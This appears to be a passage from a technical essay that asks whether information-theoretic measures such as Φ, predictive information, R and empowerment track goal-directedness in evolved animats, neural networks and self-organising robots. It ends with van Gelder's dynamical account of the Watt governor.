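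The two units that swap states, A and B, have a counterpart of this kind. Let a unit X be on when A and B differ, and let a unit Y equal A. Swapping A and B leaves X unchanged and flips Y only when X is on. The new pair's four joint states correspond to the old pair's and follow one another in the same order, and a motor that used to read A or B can recover either from X and Y. But X affects Y, while Y never affects X. Under IIT 3.0 the new pair therefore has a Φ of zero, while the swapping pair's Φ is above zero. By the 2011 formula, Φ falls from 2 bits to 1. The new pair has no more units than the old one, and it matches the old pair's behavior indefinitely because X and Y each feed back into themselves.

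He and colleagues built their own exactly matched pair, a recurrent network with 0.28 bits of integrated information and a feedforward chain with none. At a fixed response delay, the two have identical probabilities for every output given every input, so nobody can tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone, however many trials they run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. Ordinary experiments can therefore establish the difference in wiring if they record the interior units. It remains open whether that difference matters for consciousness or for goals.

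In another experiment, 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones, all with perfect accuracy. The smallest set of internal units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Different mechanisms evidently often produce equal performance, and this is not specific to Φ.

### Does the argument carry over to goals?

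Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise or the behaviourism they see behind it. Usher, Negro and colleagues argue in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the unfolding argument would also rule out functionalist theories, which Doerig and colleagues want to keep. According to functionalism, a mental state depends on its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states, and two systems could behave alike but differ in those internal relations. Usher and colleagues would allow evidence from the brain and from first-person experience alongside behaviour.

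Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that consciousness as IIT conceives it has no connection with anything measurable, and so does not affect what people report about their own experience. They think IIT may be a good theory of something else.

The argument is stronger for goal-directedness than for consciousness, provided that goal-directedness is a matter of behaviour. Pain is plausibly something beyond wincing, so it makes sense to ask whether a system that winces is in pain. But on Lee and McShea's account, being highly persistent and plastic is enough to make a system highly goal-directed. The argument then no longer needs the disputed fourth premise, and an unfolded animat is as goal-directed as the original despite its different Φ.

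This has a limit, because the memory of a chain of units is limited by its length. If a disturbance outlasts that memory, the unfolded animat forgets what it was doing while the original carries on. A behavioural account can count this as a real difference, since persistence has no built-in deadline. But the difference is in memory span, and the X and Y pair has the same unlimited memory as the swapping pair, even though there is no feedback between X and Y.

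Albantakis defends the opposite view in *A Tale of Two Animats*, which compares an integrated and a feedforward brain that both solved Task 1 perfectly.

Her argument starts with what counts as information for the system itself. Measures such as R, and programs that decode an animal's perceptions from its brain activity, find correlations between internal states and features the investigator chose. These correlations mean something to the investigator, but they may play no part in what the brain does. For information to matter to the system, some mechanism in it must be in a particular state, and that state must make a difference to other mechanisms. A goal that belongs to the system must exist as information of this kind.

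Two units that constrain each other form a system with a natural border, because each depends on the other as well as on any input from outside. In the feedforward brain, the units form a cascade of switches. An observer can draw a border around any of them, but no border is better than any other. Albantakis concludes that only the integrated brain contains something that could have a goal.

The weak point is the step from having a border to being able to have a goal. The two units that swap states have a border by this standard but pursue nothing. Albantakis agrees that integration is not enough, but her argument still makes it necessary, which excludes clear cases of pursuit. A homing torpedo can steer with a feedforward controller because its feedback runs through the water. Turning changes the sound reaching its sensors, and that sound changes how it turns. A calculation that treats the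 sensors as outside influence leaves out this loop, which brings the torpedo back on course.

Rejecting behaviourism does not justify Φ as a measure of goal-directedness either. Someone might reasonably deny that a giant table of responses has goals, and require an internal state that represents the target and steers behaviour toward it. But this functionalist requirement gives feedback between units no special role, since a chain of units can hold the target's position and a loop can fail to. A defender of Φ needs a reason why goals require a unified bearer in IIT's sense, and the strongest reason Albantakis gives comes from the theory's account of conscious experience, which the animat results cannot confirm.

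### When the rules change

When Albantakis and Tononi added new block sizes that fitted the old rules, integrated animats lost less fitness than modular ones and recovered faster. They attribute this to capacity, because an integrated brain can hold more concepts with the same number of units and connections and so has more to draw on when the task grows. Their published account is a one-page conference abstract without numbers, and it describes the more successful animats as having both integration and many concepts, so it does not separate the effects of the two. The groups also weren't assigned, since some lineages happened to evolve feedback and others did not. A lineage with feedback may have had more units in use from the start, and spare units could help with new blocks whether or not they form an integrated whole.

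By the unfolding argument, an integrated animat could be replaced with a feedforward copy that responds identically to every sequence of sensor readings, including those that the new blocks produce. The copy would have a Φ of zero, but it would lose exactly as much fitness as the original when the new blocks were introduced. The smaller initial loss therefore reflects how the integrated animats behaved, and an experimenter could have found it by testing them on the new blocks without examining their internal structure.

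The faster recovery is different because it took place over generations, not within any animat's life, and mutations act on wiring. The same change to a gene could improve an integrated brain and ruin its feedforward copy, even though the two had behaved identically until then. Wiring could therefore affect recovery independently of behaviour, but having descendants that adapt quickly does not make an animat any more intent on catching the block.

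## Can an agent score high without being adapted, or adapt while its score falls?

The animats that solved Task 1 perfectly were all well adapted, so the differences in their Φ don't show how a measure behaves in an agent that cannot do its task. If a high score is sufficient evidence of adaptation, agents that fail their task should not score high. If a high score is necessary for adaptation, a lineage should not improve while its score falls. If the score ranks agents, the higher scorer of any two on the same task should also perform better. These claims are independent, and different experiments count against each.

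### Evolved and random networks with the same score

Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, compared networks that had evolved to do a task with random ones that couldn't do it. They use "predictive information" to mean $I(N_t : S_{t+\delta t})$, where $N$ is the network's activity and $S$ is the stimulus it receives. This measures how much the network's present activity reveals about what it will sense next. The formula doesn't include the network's output. Here it is called stimulus prediction, to distinguish it from the other quantities that share the name.

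Their task was relational categorisation, which means judging a thing by comparing it with another. The network receives a cue, a signal with a strength between 3 and 11, for 5 units of time, then nothing for 10 units, then a probe for 5 units that is one step stronger or weaker than the cue. It should output +1 if the probe is stronger and −1 if it is weaker. A probe of 7 is stronger than a cue of 6 but weaker than a cue of 8, so the network has to retain the cue through the delay.

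Each network had three neurons whose activity changed continuously and fed back on the others. Candadai and Izquierdo ran evolution 100 times, each time with 100 candidate networks over 500 generations, and every run produced a network that could do the task. The best network scored 93.12%. It categorised every probe correctly and lost points only because its output was not exactly +1 or −1. They then made 100 random networks by shuffling the evolved parameters within each type, so that input weights, for example, were exchanged only with other input weights. The shuffled networks had parameters in the same ranges but couldn't do the task.

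Averaged over the whole task, stimulus prediction was similar in the two groups. While the cue was on, both groups also carried the same amount of information about the upcoming probe.

This happens because of how the experimenters paired the signals. Suppose the cue is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 11. Uncertainty about the probe is then about 3.4 bits before the cue is known and 1 bit after. A network whose activity registers the cue exactly therefore carries about 2.4 bits of information about the probe, even if it loses the cue a moment later and cannot compare two numbers.

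So a high score on this measure is not sufficient evidence of adaptation. The comparison between evolved and random networks is fair because their outputs did not affect the stimulus, so both received the same input. In the maze, however, poor animats meet less varied sensor readings, which may account for some of the gap between their scores and those of good animats.

Candadai and Izquierdo conclude that regularities in the environment induce this information in any network, but that conclusion is too broad. Their networks were small and, in the main experiments, free of noise. *Infinitely large, randomly wired sensors cannot predict their input* shows that very large random systems fail to predict unless they are close to deterministic. Even a high value guarantees little because, as the same paper explains, the information a sensor's state carries about its next input is an upper bound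 on how much faster a population can grow by using that sensor's memory. A population reaches the bound only if its members act well on what they have registered, which the shuffled networks did not do.

Φ has a similar problem, since many unfit animats in the maze had a high Φ. A recent experiment with learning agents is more striking. Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, studied agents that move around a small grid and learn to predict what they will observe, without any reward. Each agent has a slowly changing internal state of twelve variables that accumulates the agent's history. Pae measured $\Phi_r$, a relative of Φ, in that state and found an average of 1.42 for 30 trained agents and 2.98 for untrained agents of the same design.

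Shuffling the time steps in the trained agents reduced the score from 1.42 to 0.009, so the score did not come merely from how the values were distributed. The recurrent design makes an agent's state depend on its own past even before the agent has learned anything. Pae could see an effect of learning only by splitting the score into components. With training, the total fell, but the component for the information the whole state carries about its own future went from negative to positive. Pae compared trained agents with untrained ones but did not grade them on a task, so the result does not show whether successful agents score differently from unsuccessful ones.

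### Tracing information to its source

To find out what distinguishes an adapted network, Candadai and Izquierdo asked where its information comes from. They first built two systems for which they knew the answer. In one, a network that had evolved to oscillate on its own drove its environment and received nothing back. In the other, a random network received a recording of the same oscillation. Stimulus prediction was about equal in both, even though only the first network generated the pattern.

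Their method for separating the two is partial information decomposition, which splits the information that several variables carry about a target into what each carries alone, what they share, and what only their combination reveals. Let $Y$ be the coming stimulus. The information about $Y$ that the network's present activity $N_t$ owes to its own earlier activity is

$$T_{\text{network}} = \mathrm{Red}(Y;\,[N_{t-1},S_{t-1}],\,N_t) - \mathrm{Red}(Y;\,S_{t-1},\,N_t)$$

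where $\mathrm{Red}$ is the information about $Y$ that two sources have in common. The left-hand term covers everything that the present activity has inherited from the past network and the past stimulus together. Subtracting the part that the past stimulus could have supplied leaves the network's own contribution. Exchanging the roles of $N_{t-1}$ and $S_{t-1}$ in the formula gives the contribution of the environment.

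Candadai and Izquierdo calculated these quantities separately for each moment, across many trials. Averaging over time hides where the information comes from, because a network and its environment soon synchronize and then carry the same information. At the start of a trial, the information came only from the network in the self-driven oscillators and from the environment in the passive networks.

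While the cue was on in the categorisation task, the information came from the environment in both evolved and random networks. Both began the delay with similar amounts of information about the probe, but by the end the evolved networks had kept theirs and the random networks had lost much of theirs. Information that comes from the network itself therefore did depend on dynamics that evolution had shaped.

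Researchers disagree about how to measure the shared information in this decomposition. Candadai and Izquierdo chose a definition that rules out negative quantities with four variables. But it compares amounts of information, so it can count two sources as sharing a bit when each reveals something different. Their main result does not depend on this choice. The stimulus is off during the delay and carries no information, so the subtracted term is zero. In a noiseless network, this leaves the ordinary mutual information between the network's activity and the probe. The finding therefore means that evolved networks still retain information about the cue when the probe arrives, and shuffled ones mostly do not.

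Their last experiment changed the task so that the probe could take any of nine values after a given cue, instead of two. The evolved networks performed the comparison equally well without further training, but their score for stimulus prediction during the cue dropped significantly because the cue now revealed much less about the probe. The score is therefore not a valid way to rank agents from different environments, even when they have the same task.

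### When memory takes over from the sensors

Sensorimotor information fails in the opposite direction, by falling as agents improve. Suppose an animat has one sensor and one motor, and one stored bit from earlier in its life. Sensor and stored bit are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and are unrelated to each other. At some steps the motor copies the sensor, and at others it copies the stored bit, with nothing in the sensor reading to show which. If memory governs a fraction $m$ of the steps, the motor matches the sensor with probability $1 - m/2$, and the sensorimotor information is

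$$I(S_t : A_{t+1}) = 1 - h(m/2)$$

where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. With no use of memory, the value is 1 bit. It is 0.53 when memory governs a fifth of the steps, 0.19 when it governs half, and zero when it governs all of them. If the stored bit is the better guide to where the animat should go, as the beacon's signal is in the maze, fitness rises all the way down.

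An animat that navigates wholly from memory, the limiting case that Edlund and colleagues consider, could thus do its task perfectly with zero sensorimotor information. They also mention a brain that dreams instead of acting. Its sensors and motors do not vary, so its sensorimotor information is also zero, although its Φ could still be high. Sensorimotor information therefore cannot distinguish an agent that performs its task perfectly from memory from one that does not act.

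Sensorimotor information can also fall in practice while fitness rises. In Task 1 of the block-catching games, a direct connection from a sensor to a motor improves fitness, so the early animats evolved such connections and had high sensorimotor information. That information then dropped over roughly the first 20,000 generations, while average fitness reached about 82% within 5,000 generations and more than 93% by the end. Albantakis and colleagues attribute the drop to memory, with the internal units increasingly driving the motors. In Task 4, direct connections alone do not help, so sensorimotor information had no early peak.

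Memory may not fully explain the fall in sensorimotor information. In two lines that reached perfect fitness in Task 1, one with a modular brain and one with an integrated brain, the fall followed a drop in the entropy of the sensors. An animat that positions itself well may see a narrower range of sensor readings, which lowers the maximum possible sensorimotor information whether or not the animat uses memory.

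In the maze, the score did not always fall with memory, and its minimum rose with fitness. An animat there has to react to walls however well it remembers the beacon. But in one run that reached 74% fitness, Edlund and colleagues found that sensorimotor information was a poor guide to performance. That animat's memory unit stored left as the default direction for the next beacon, switched to right when the animat met a beacon pointing right, and stayed there until the animat had made that move. The motors also fed back into the unit, so the animat's next step depended on its current motion as well as on what it sensed.

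These cases show that animats can adapt without a rise in sensorimotor information. They also count against using sensorimotor information to rank animats within a single task, since the later, fitter animats of Task 1 scored lower on it than their ancestors. Whether a fit animat can do without sensorimotor information entirely depends on whether the task ever requires a response to something new.

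### Learning that lowers Φ

Φ is supposed to work better for agents with memory, and in the block-catching games it rose with the memory that a task required. But in one line, Φ fell to zero as fitness jumped. Sheneman and colleagues found that Φ fell more systematically in animats that learn during their lives, unlike the animats discussed so far.

The animats live on a 64 by 64 grid, where an arrow in each cell shows the shortest way to a goal 32 steps from the start. Following arrows needs no memory, so the experimenters scrambled the controls. The animat has four actions, and which one moves it forward, turns it left, turns it right or makes it wait changes from trial to trial. It meets all 24 possible arrangements. In each trial it has 512 time steps to find out what its actions do and to reach the goal as often as it can.

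It learns through feedback gates, which are logic gates with two additional inputs, one for positive and one for negative feedback. Positive feedback makes the gate more likely to repeat the output it just gave for the same input pattern, and negative feedback makes it less likely. No teacher sends these signals, so the brain has to evolve its own way of detecting whether an action worked. In earlier work with such gates, *Evolving autonomous learning in cognitive networks*, Sheneman and Hintze (2017) found that the gates' probability tables became specific to each of the 24 orders. Some rows settled on a single likely output, while rows for input patterns that the animat apparently never met did not change.

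Sheneman and colleagues evolved 200 populations for 200,000 generations. They kept the 13 in which the final animats reached the goal at least twice as often with feedback as without it. Computing Φ under IIT 3.0 would have taken about a day for one animat at one moment, so they used atomic Φ. They also devised an interventional version and computed it every 50 time steps of an animat's life to track how learning changed its brain.

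Integrated information fell during the animats' lives. Over evolution, its values at birth and at the end of life both fell, and so did atomic Φ calculated from recorded behaviour. Sheneman and colleagues plot these declines but do not give their size in numbers. They write in the abstract that learning increases the ability to integrate information, but they report a decrease in the results and conclusions.

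The fall in Φ within a lifetime is the stronger evidence, because the same animat, with the same wiring and task, does better after learning than before. More monotonous behaviour cannot explain the fall, since the experimenters imposed the brain states themselves. A ranking by Φ would therefore place the animat higher as a beginner than after it had mastered its controls.

While Φ fell over the animats' lifetimes, the mutual information between the inputs and outputs of their gates rose, and this increase grew larger over evolution. Sheneman and colleagues interpret the fall in Φ as streamlining, comparing it to a footballer whose kick becomes almost a reflex. But the size of the fall does not grade learning either, since later generations learned better yet their Φ fell less during their lives, though the trend was weak (a correlation of 0.224). Sheneman and colleagues suggest that large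 changes to a gate take time, so evolution favoured brains that had less to change.

A theoretical model gives a possible reason for declines like these. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), atomic Φ in a simple network is

$$\Phi_{\text{atom}} = \frac{\lambda^2}{2(1-\lambda^2)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the effective interaction between units. Early in learning, the units are undecided and their connections strengthen, so $\lambda$ rises. Later each unit settles firmly on one response and reacts less to the others, so $\lambda$ drops and then levels off. If it went from 0.4 to 0.8 and back to 0.6, Φ would go from 0.10 to 0.89 and then to 0.28. This is one scenario that the model permits, not a law of learning. But where Φ follows such a hill, a half-trained network can outscore a fully trained one, and a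 value on the slope could belong to either a novice or an expert.

Fitter animats still need a minimum Φ, which also appeared in these experiments. But an animat that starts well above the minimum can adapt by lowering its Φ towards it.

### Discounting what the environment supplies

Supporters of information measures can reasonably reply that the random networks scored high on stimulus prediction because the environment supplied the information, so a better measure should count only what the network itself contributes. Candadai and Izquierdo's decomposition does this, and it separated their evolved networks from the random ones.

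Marstaller and colleagues' measure, R, follows the same principle by discounting the information that the sensors currently provide. In the categorisation task, R for the cue's value would be near zero in every network while the cue is on. During the delay the sensors carry no information about the cue, so R would equal all the information that the network holds about it, and R should be higher at the end of the delay in the evolved networks. Marstaller and colleagues point out that a representation, unlike a sensor reading, can be wrong because it persists after the world has changed. They expect R to predict an agent's long-term success.

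A corrected measure of this kind also avoids the problem of falling sensorimotor information, because navigating from memory raises R. Edlund and colleagues instead suggest including earlier sensor readings. A small extension is not enough, because Albantakis and colleagues measured sensorimotor information over two steps instead of one and found much the same pattern, with somewhat lower values.

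The correction helps less with ranking agents across environments. If the experimenter measures information about the probe, the network's own contribution during the delay must also shrink when the cue reveals less about the probe. That contribution stays the same only if the experimenter measures information about the cue instead, so, as with R, someone has to choose which feature matters.

Even with the correction, an agent can score high without being adapted. If we reverse the sign of the output of an evolved network that does the categorisation task perfectly, it remembers the cue exactly as before, so its corrected score is unchanged, but it gets every probe wrong. The oscillators that drove their own environment are another example. All their information comes from the network, but they receive no input, so they cannot respond to anything that happens around them.

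Φ raises a different difficulty. Pae's untrained agents scored high because of the recurrent design of their internal state, not because of their environment. If we subtracted the untrained average as a baseline, the trained agents would score −1.56, and learning to predict the world would count as a loss.

The defence therefore shows only that a measure that removes the environment's share can detect whether an agent retains something its task requires after its sensors stop supplying it. The evidence so far comes from networks that cannot influence their own input. Candadai and Izquierdo acknowledge that extending the method to a freely moving animal will be harder, because an animal's movements create some of the regularities it then senses.

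## Does selecting for a higher score produce better pursuit of a goal?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers selected agents for success at a task and computed the scores afterwards. A correlation found that way cannot show whether a high score helps an agent pursue a goal or only accompanies success. Researchers could test this by selecting for Φ or R directly, but Adami left open what would happen.

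If selecting for a higher score did improve goal pursuit, there would be two possible explanations. More integration or representation may itself make an agent more goal-directed. Selecting for the score alone should then produce agents that pursue something, even without a task. Or rewarding the score may only help evolution find good brains sooner, in which case it should work only alongside a task that supplies the goal.

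### A bonus for the score

Evolution can get stuck with a mediocre brain when every small change makes it worse, even though much better brains exist. To help evolution get past this, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*, let an animat's chance of reproducing depend partly on a property of its brain. They tried eight such properties, including Φ, R, two versions of predictive information and the Gamma index, which is the share of possible connections that a network has. The two tasks were catching blocks and generating random numbers.

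In 128 runs of 10,000 generations, selecting for a measure alongside the task score improved block-catching for five of the eight measures and worsened it for both versions of predictive information. Schossau and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects but give no numbers, and their results and conclusions are inconsistent about the Gamma index. They also tried selecting for a measure without the task score, and report the outcome for the random-number task, where performance barely changed. This favours the search explanation, although it doesn't rule out that the animats became better at reaching some outcome that nobody was scoring.

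Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, a doctoral thesis, studied the bonus for R in more detail. The fitness formula was

$$W = 1.1^{\,C-I}\left(1+\frac{R}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where $C$ and $I$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions and $R_{\max}$ is the highest R possible. Turning one mistake into a correct decision raises $C-I$ by 2 and multiplies fitness by 1.21. The bonus can at most double fitness, so even a perfect R is worth fewer than four corrected mistakes. It mostly decides between animats that perform about equally well.

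According to Kirkpatrick, the bonus helps because mutations that store more information about the world usually bring no immediate benefit, though better performance often requires that information later. It makes these mutations advantageous at once, so they spread before the rest of the brain can use the information.

If this is right, the bonus should help only brains that have difficulty evolving representations. Kirkpatrick tested this with three kinds of controller, using 400 runs of 40,000 generations for each condition. The first was a Markov brain whose gates perform arithmetic and logic. The second computed each motor state and memory unit with a separate formula, and the third computed them all with a single formula. The bonus raised R in all three, but it clearly improved block-catching only in the single-formula brains, which had evolved the least R without it. Performance hardly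 changed in the brains with separate formulas. If R measured how well an agent pursues its goal, raising it should have improved their performance too.

Another of Kirkpatrick's experiments is more favourable to R. Kirkpatrick evolved Markov brains with and without the bonus in eight versions of block-catching, which differed in block sizes and the gap between sensors, then tested them in versions they had not evolved in. Wherever the difference was significant, the brains that had evolved with the bonus did better. This is close to plasticity, but the bonus had also improved performance on the original task, so these brains may just have been better at block-catching in general. Kirkpatrick looked for differences in structure and components that could explain the gain, but attributed it to the way evolution proceeds.

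### Robots with no task

Robots that maximise a score and nothing else provide a purer test. Much of this work comes from Nihat Ay, Ralf Der and their colleagues in Leipzig. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, considered predictive information both as a measure of a robot's behaviour and as something for it to maximise. They meant the predictive information of the sensors, which in its one-step form is

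$$I(S_t : S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t)$$

The first term rewards variety in what the robot senses, and the second penalises sensations it could not have predicted from the previous ones. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that the score is zero for both complete order and complete randomness. A robot therefore scores zero if it stands still or if its sensor readings follow no pattern.

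Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, used a learning rule that raises this score to train simulated two-wheeled robots, either alone or hinged together in chains of three or five. In one version, each wheel had its own controller, which sensed only that wheel's speed and could not communicate with the other controllers. A chain moves only if most of its wheels push the same way. Without any reward for cooperation or exploration, the chains learned to move in long continuous stretches, and the five-robot chain with a controller for each wheel was the quickest to explore its arena well.

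However, the score did not rank the robots by how well they explored. The five-robot chain explored faster than the single robot with two controllers, but its score per robot was lower, at 2.39 bits compared with 4.01.

The single robot's controllers distinguished four ranges of wheel speed, two forwards and two backwards. Each wheel alternated between the faster and the slower speed in one direction. The faster speed was always followed by the slower one. The slower speed was followed by the faster one about 95% of the time, and otherwise the wheel could change direction. If all four ranges occur equally often, the entropy is 2 bits and the remaining uncertainty averages about 0.15 bits, which gives a score of about 1.85. The robot scored 1.80. So a wheel can get close to the maximum by jittering predictably. Zahedi and colleagues warn that one cannot infer specific changes in behaviour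 from a rise in the score.

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, used a version of the score that the robot computes over a short window of time, so that its controller can keep changing as it moves. One of their robots, the Armband, is a flexible loop with 18 joints. Each joint has one artificial neuron, which senses only that joint. The loop barely moved when the connections were fixed, but when they changed quickly to raise the score, it began to roll, climbed over obstacles and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped moving when the experimenters stopped the changes.

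Martius and colleagues also gave the same rule to a humanoid robot with 17 joints on flat ground, hanging from an elastic cord, clinging to a high bar and stuck in a narrow pit. Each run started with the same controller and lasted 40 simulated minutes. The connection strengths that developed formed distinct groups by setting. The rule has no term for standing up or climbing out, so the robot's body and surroundings determined which movements appeared. Martius, Jahn and colleagues later tried the method on a real robot in *Self-Exploration of the Stumpy Robot with Predictive Information Maximization*.

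Martius and colleagues call this "goal-free exploration", and the Armband's behavior fits that description. It resumes rolling after an obstacle, which resembles persistence, but it reverses when it hits a wall, so it is not keeping to a direction or heading for a place. Other researchers had evolved a controller that made the Armband roll in a given direction, which required a fitness function for the task and many generations.

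The score itself does not seem to be the goal. The learning rule climbs towards higher values, but in Martius and colleagues' simplest example, a single neuron that senses its own output, the score does not settle at its maximum. The rule destabilises whichever state the neuron is in, and the score rises until the neuron jumps to the opposite state, then drops, and the cycle repeats. This is the reverse of persistence, because the neuron keeps disturbing itself. Maximising an information measure can therefore produce coordinated, varied behaviour that responds to obstacles, without any outcome that the robot reliably reaches or keeps.

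### When the robot gets a task

Exploration might still prepare a robot to pursue a goal once it has one. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tested this by adding the predictive information of the sensors to a task reward as a bonus. In their hardest task, a six-legged robot had to escape from a walled arena and got no task reward until it was outside, so early changes to its controller gave it little to learn from. The table shows how many rounds of updates it needed to learn to escape reliably, with the bonus scaled to 1% of the task reward.

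| Height of the walls | Task reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The bonus made learning up to five times as fast. But by the end of training, the robots with the bonus performed no better than the others, and sometimes worse. On an easier task, walking as far as possible on flat ground, the bonus had no noticeable effect.

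Zahedi and colleagues also tried a bonus for sensor entropy alone, which rewards variety whether or not it is predictable. It did at least as well as the predictive information bonus in every experiment. So variety seems to have produced the gain, by making the robot try enough different things to find the reward. They suggest reducing the bonus as learning proceeds, which makes sense if it only helps the robot search. If predictive information were part of pursuing the goal well, there would be no reason to phase it out.

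They also included a task that conflicts with the bonus. A cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it balanced in the centre of its track. When the cart does this perfectly, its sensor readings hardly change, so entropy and predictive information are both low. A small bonus sped up early learning, but the improvement was not significant. The measure has the same problem with a homing torpedo or a thermostat, because the better either one holds its course or temperature, the less its sensor readings change.

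Zahedi and colleagues cite a contrary result from Mikhail Prokopenko and others, who evolved a snake-like robot with predictive information as part of its fitness. It moved more robustly than robots selected only for distance travelled. The measure covered the state of the whole body over space and time, rather than one step of a few sensors. Robustness is a sign of persistence, so a well-chosen measure can promote a property that matters for pursuit. But the robot still needed a reward for distance to give it a goal.

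### Can maximising information work against pursuit?

Balancing a pole is one case where information and success conflict. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) argue in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the conflict is more general. They consider a person with one of $N$ possible goals and a robot that is supposed to help without knowing which.

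The robot could maximise the person's empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about the states that follow. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could bring about. The definition includes no goal, but seeking high empowerment can look purposeful. Martius and colleagues note that maximising it works for balancing a pole, presumably because an upright pole leaves more options open than a fallen one.

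Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. The information that its actions actually generate is called directed information:

$$I(A \to \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t} : S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $A_{1:t}$ are the actions up to that step, and $\xi$ is the whole sequence of states. The formula adds up what the actions reveal about each new state beyond what earlier states had already revealed. The argument then goes as follows:

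1. The world responds to the person's actions, not to their wishes, so the goal $G$ can affect events only through the actions.
2. Directed information therefore splits into two parts, $I(A \to \xi) = I(G:\xi) + I(A \to \xi \mid G)$. The first part, "goal revelation", is what an observer of the events learns about which goal the person has. The other part comes from variation in the actions that the goal does not explain, such as exploration or noise.
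3. If pursuit is deterministic, the goal and the events so far fix every action, so the unexplained part is zero.
4. What remains cannot exceed the uncertainty about the goal, which is $\log_2 N$ bits. If there is only one possible goal, it is zero.
5. Empowerment is the highest directed information that any behaviour could generate, and in a rich environment it is far above $\log_2 N$. An agent can reach it only by varying its actions in ways that its goal does not require.

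Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are "opposite activities". In one example, a person can enter one of four rooms at any of three steps, or wait throughout. There are 13 possible courses of events, so empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits. A person who goes straight to the room they want always gets there and generates 2 bits of directed information. To maximise directed information, they would have to choose each of the 13 courses equally often, whatever their goal, and would enter the right room 3 times in 13.

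The example also shows that "opposite" is too strong. If it doesn't matter when the person arrives, they can pick the moment at random and still always enter the right room. This random choice generates $\log_2 12$, or about 3.58 bits, which is nearly the maximum. Random variation hinders pursuit only when it affects something the goal depends on, and a goal that can be reached by many routes allows a lot of it.

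The argument also assumes that the goal comes from a known list and stays fixed for a limited period, and that everyone can see the full state of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that rational pursuit tends to become deterministic, which is plausible under those conditions. It is less plausible for an animat with a few sensors and no memory, which may need random moves to get out of a dead end, or for a prey animal, which may need them to keep a predator from anticipating it.

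Their other results do not depend on deterministic pursuit being typical. Suppose the robot can either make the doors to the four rooms work or activate a board of seven switches that are useless for every goal. Over three steps, the board gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the doors give 3.70, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the board and leaves every goal out of reach.

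Maximising goal revelation doesn't guarantee better pursuit of a goal either. In another example, a person with two possible goals achieves the one they want 90% of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal produces the other's outcome, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. The categorising network with its output reversed had the same problem.

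Sensorimotor information uses different variables, so the argument does not apply to it directly. A fully deterministic animat can score well on it by responding differently to different sensor readings. But in the maze, an animat can reach the maximum of 2 bits only by using all four motor states equally often. One of those states is standing still, so the animat would be motionless a quarter of the time.

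## Does a dynamical account explain purposive behaviour better than an informational one?

Selecting agents for a higher score has so far produced lively behaviour, but no outcome that the agents reliably head for. Some cognitive scientists think that explaining behaviour directed at an outcome requires a different kind of mathematics, dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes from moment to moment, where those changes lead, and how the system responds when disturbed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for this approach in the 1990s, using the example of a device that controls steam engines.

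### The governor

A steam engine speeds up or slows down as its load and steam pressure change. James Watt kept the speed steady with a governor, adapting a technology already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing, and the rising arms close the steam valve through a linkage. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

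Van Gelder describes the motion of the arms with the equation

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $\omega$ the engine's speed, $n$ the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third slows them. The arms rest where the first two terms cancel, which for a fast enough spindle means

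$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}$$

If the arms are half a metre long, they sit at about 39° when the spindle turns 48 times a minute and at about 57° when it turns 57 times a minute.

A state space is the set of all the states a system could be in. For the arms alone it is a plane, with their angle on one axis and its rate of change on the other, and the movement of the arms traces a path across it. While the engine's speed stays fixed, paths that start near the resting point end up there, because friction keeps the arms from swinging for ever. Such a point is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it are its basin of attraction.

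When the speed of a working engine changes, the attractor moves and the governor's arms move toward it. The arms' new angle changes the steam supply, which changes the speed again. Two systems are coupled when each affects how the other changes. Dynamical accounts of behaviour treat an animal and its surroundings as one coupled agent-environment system.

Van Gelder (1995) argued that it is "misleading" to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. In his view, a state counts as a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something, and the standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also argued that standing for something is too simple a relation to describe how the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. The governor does not work in separate steps that could count as operations on a representation, either.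 He thought that if a device can regulate something so well without representing it, perhaps minds can too.

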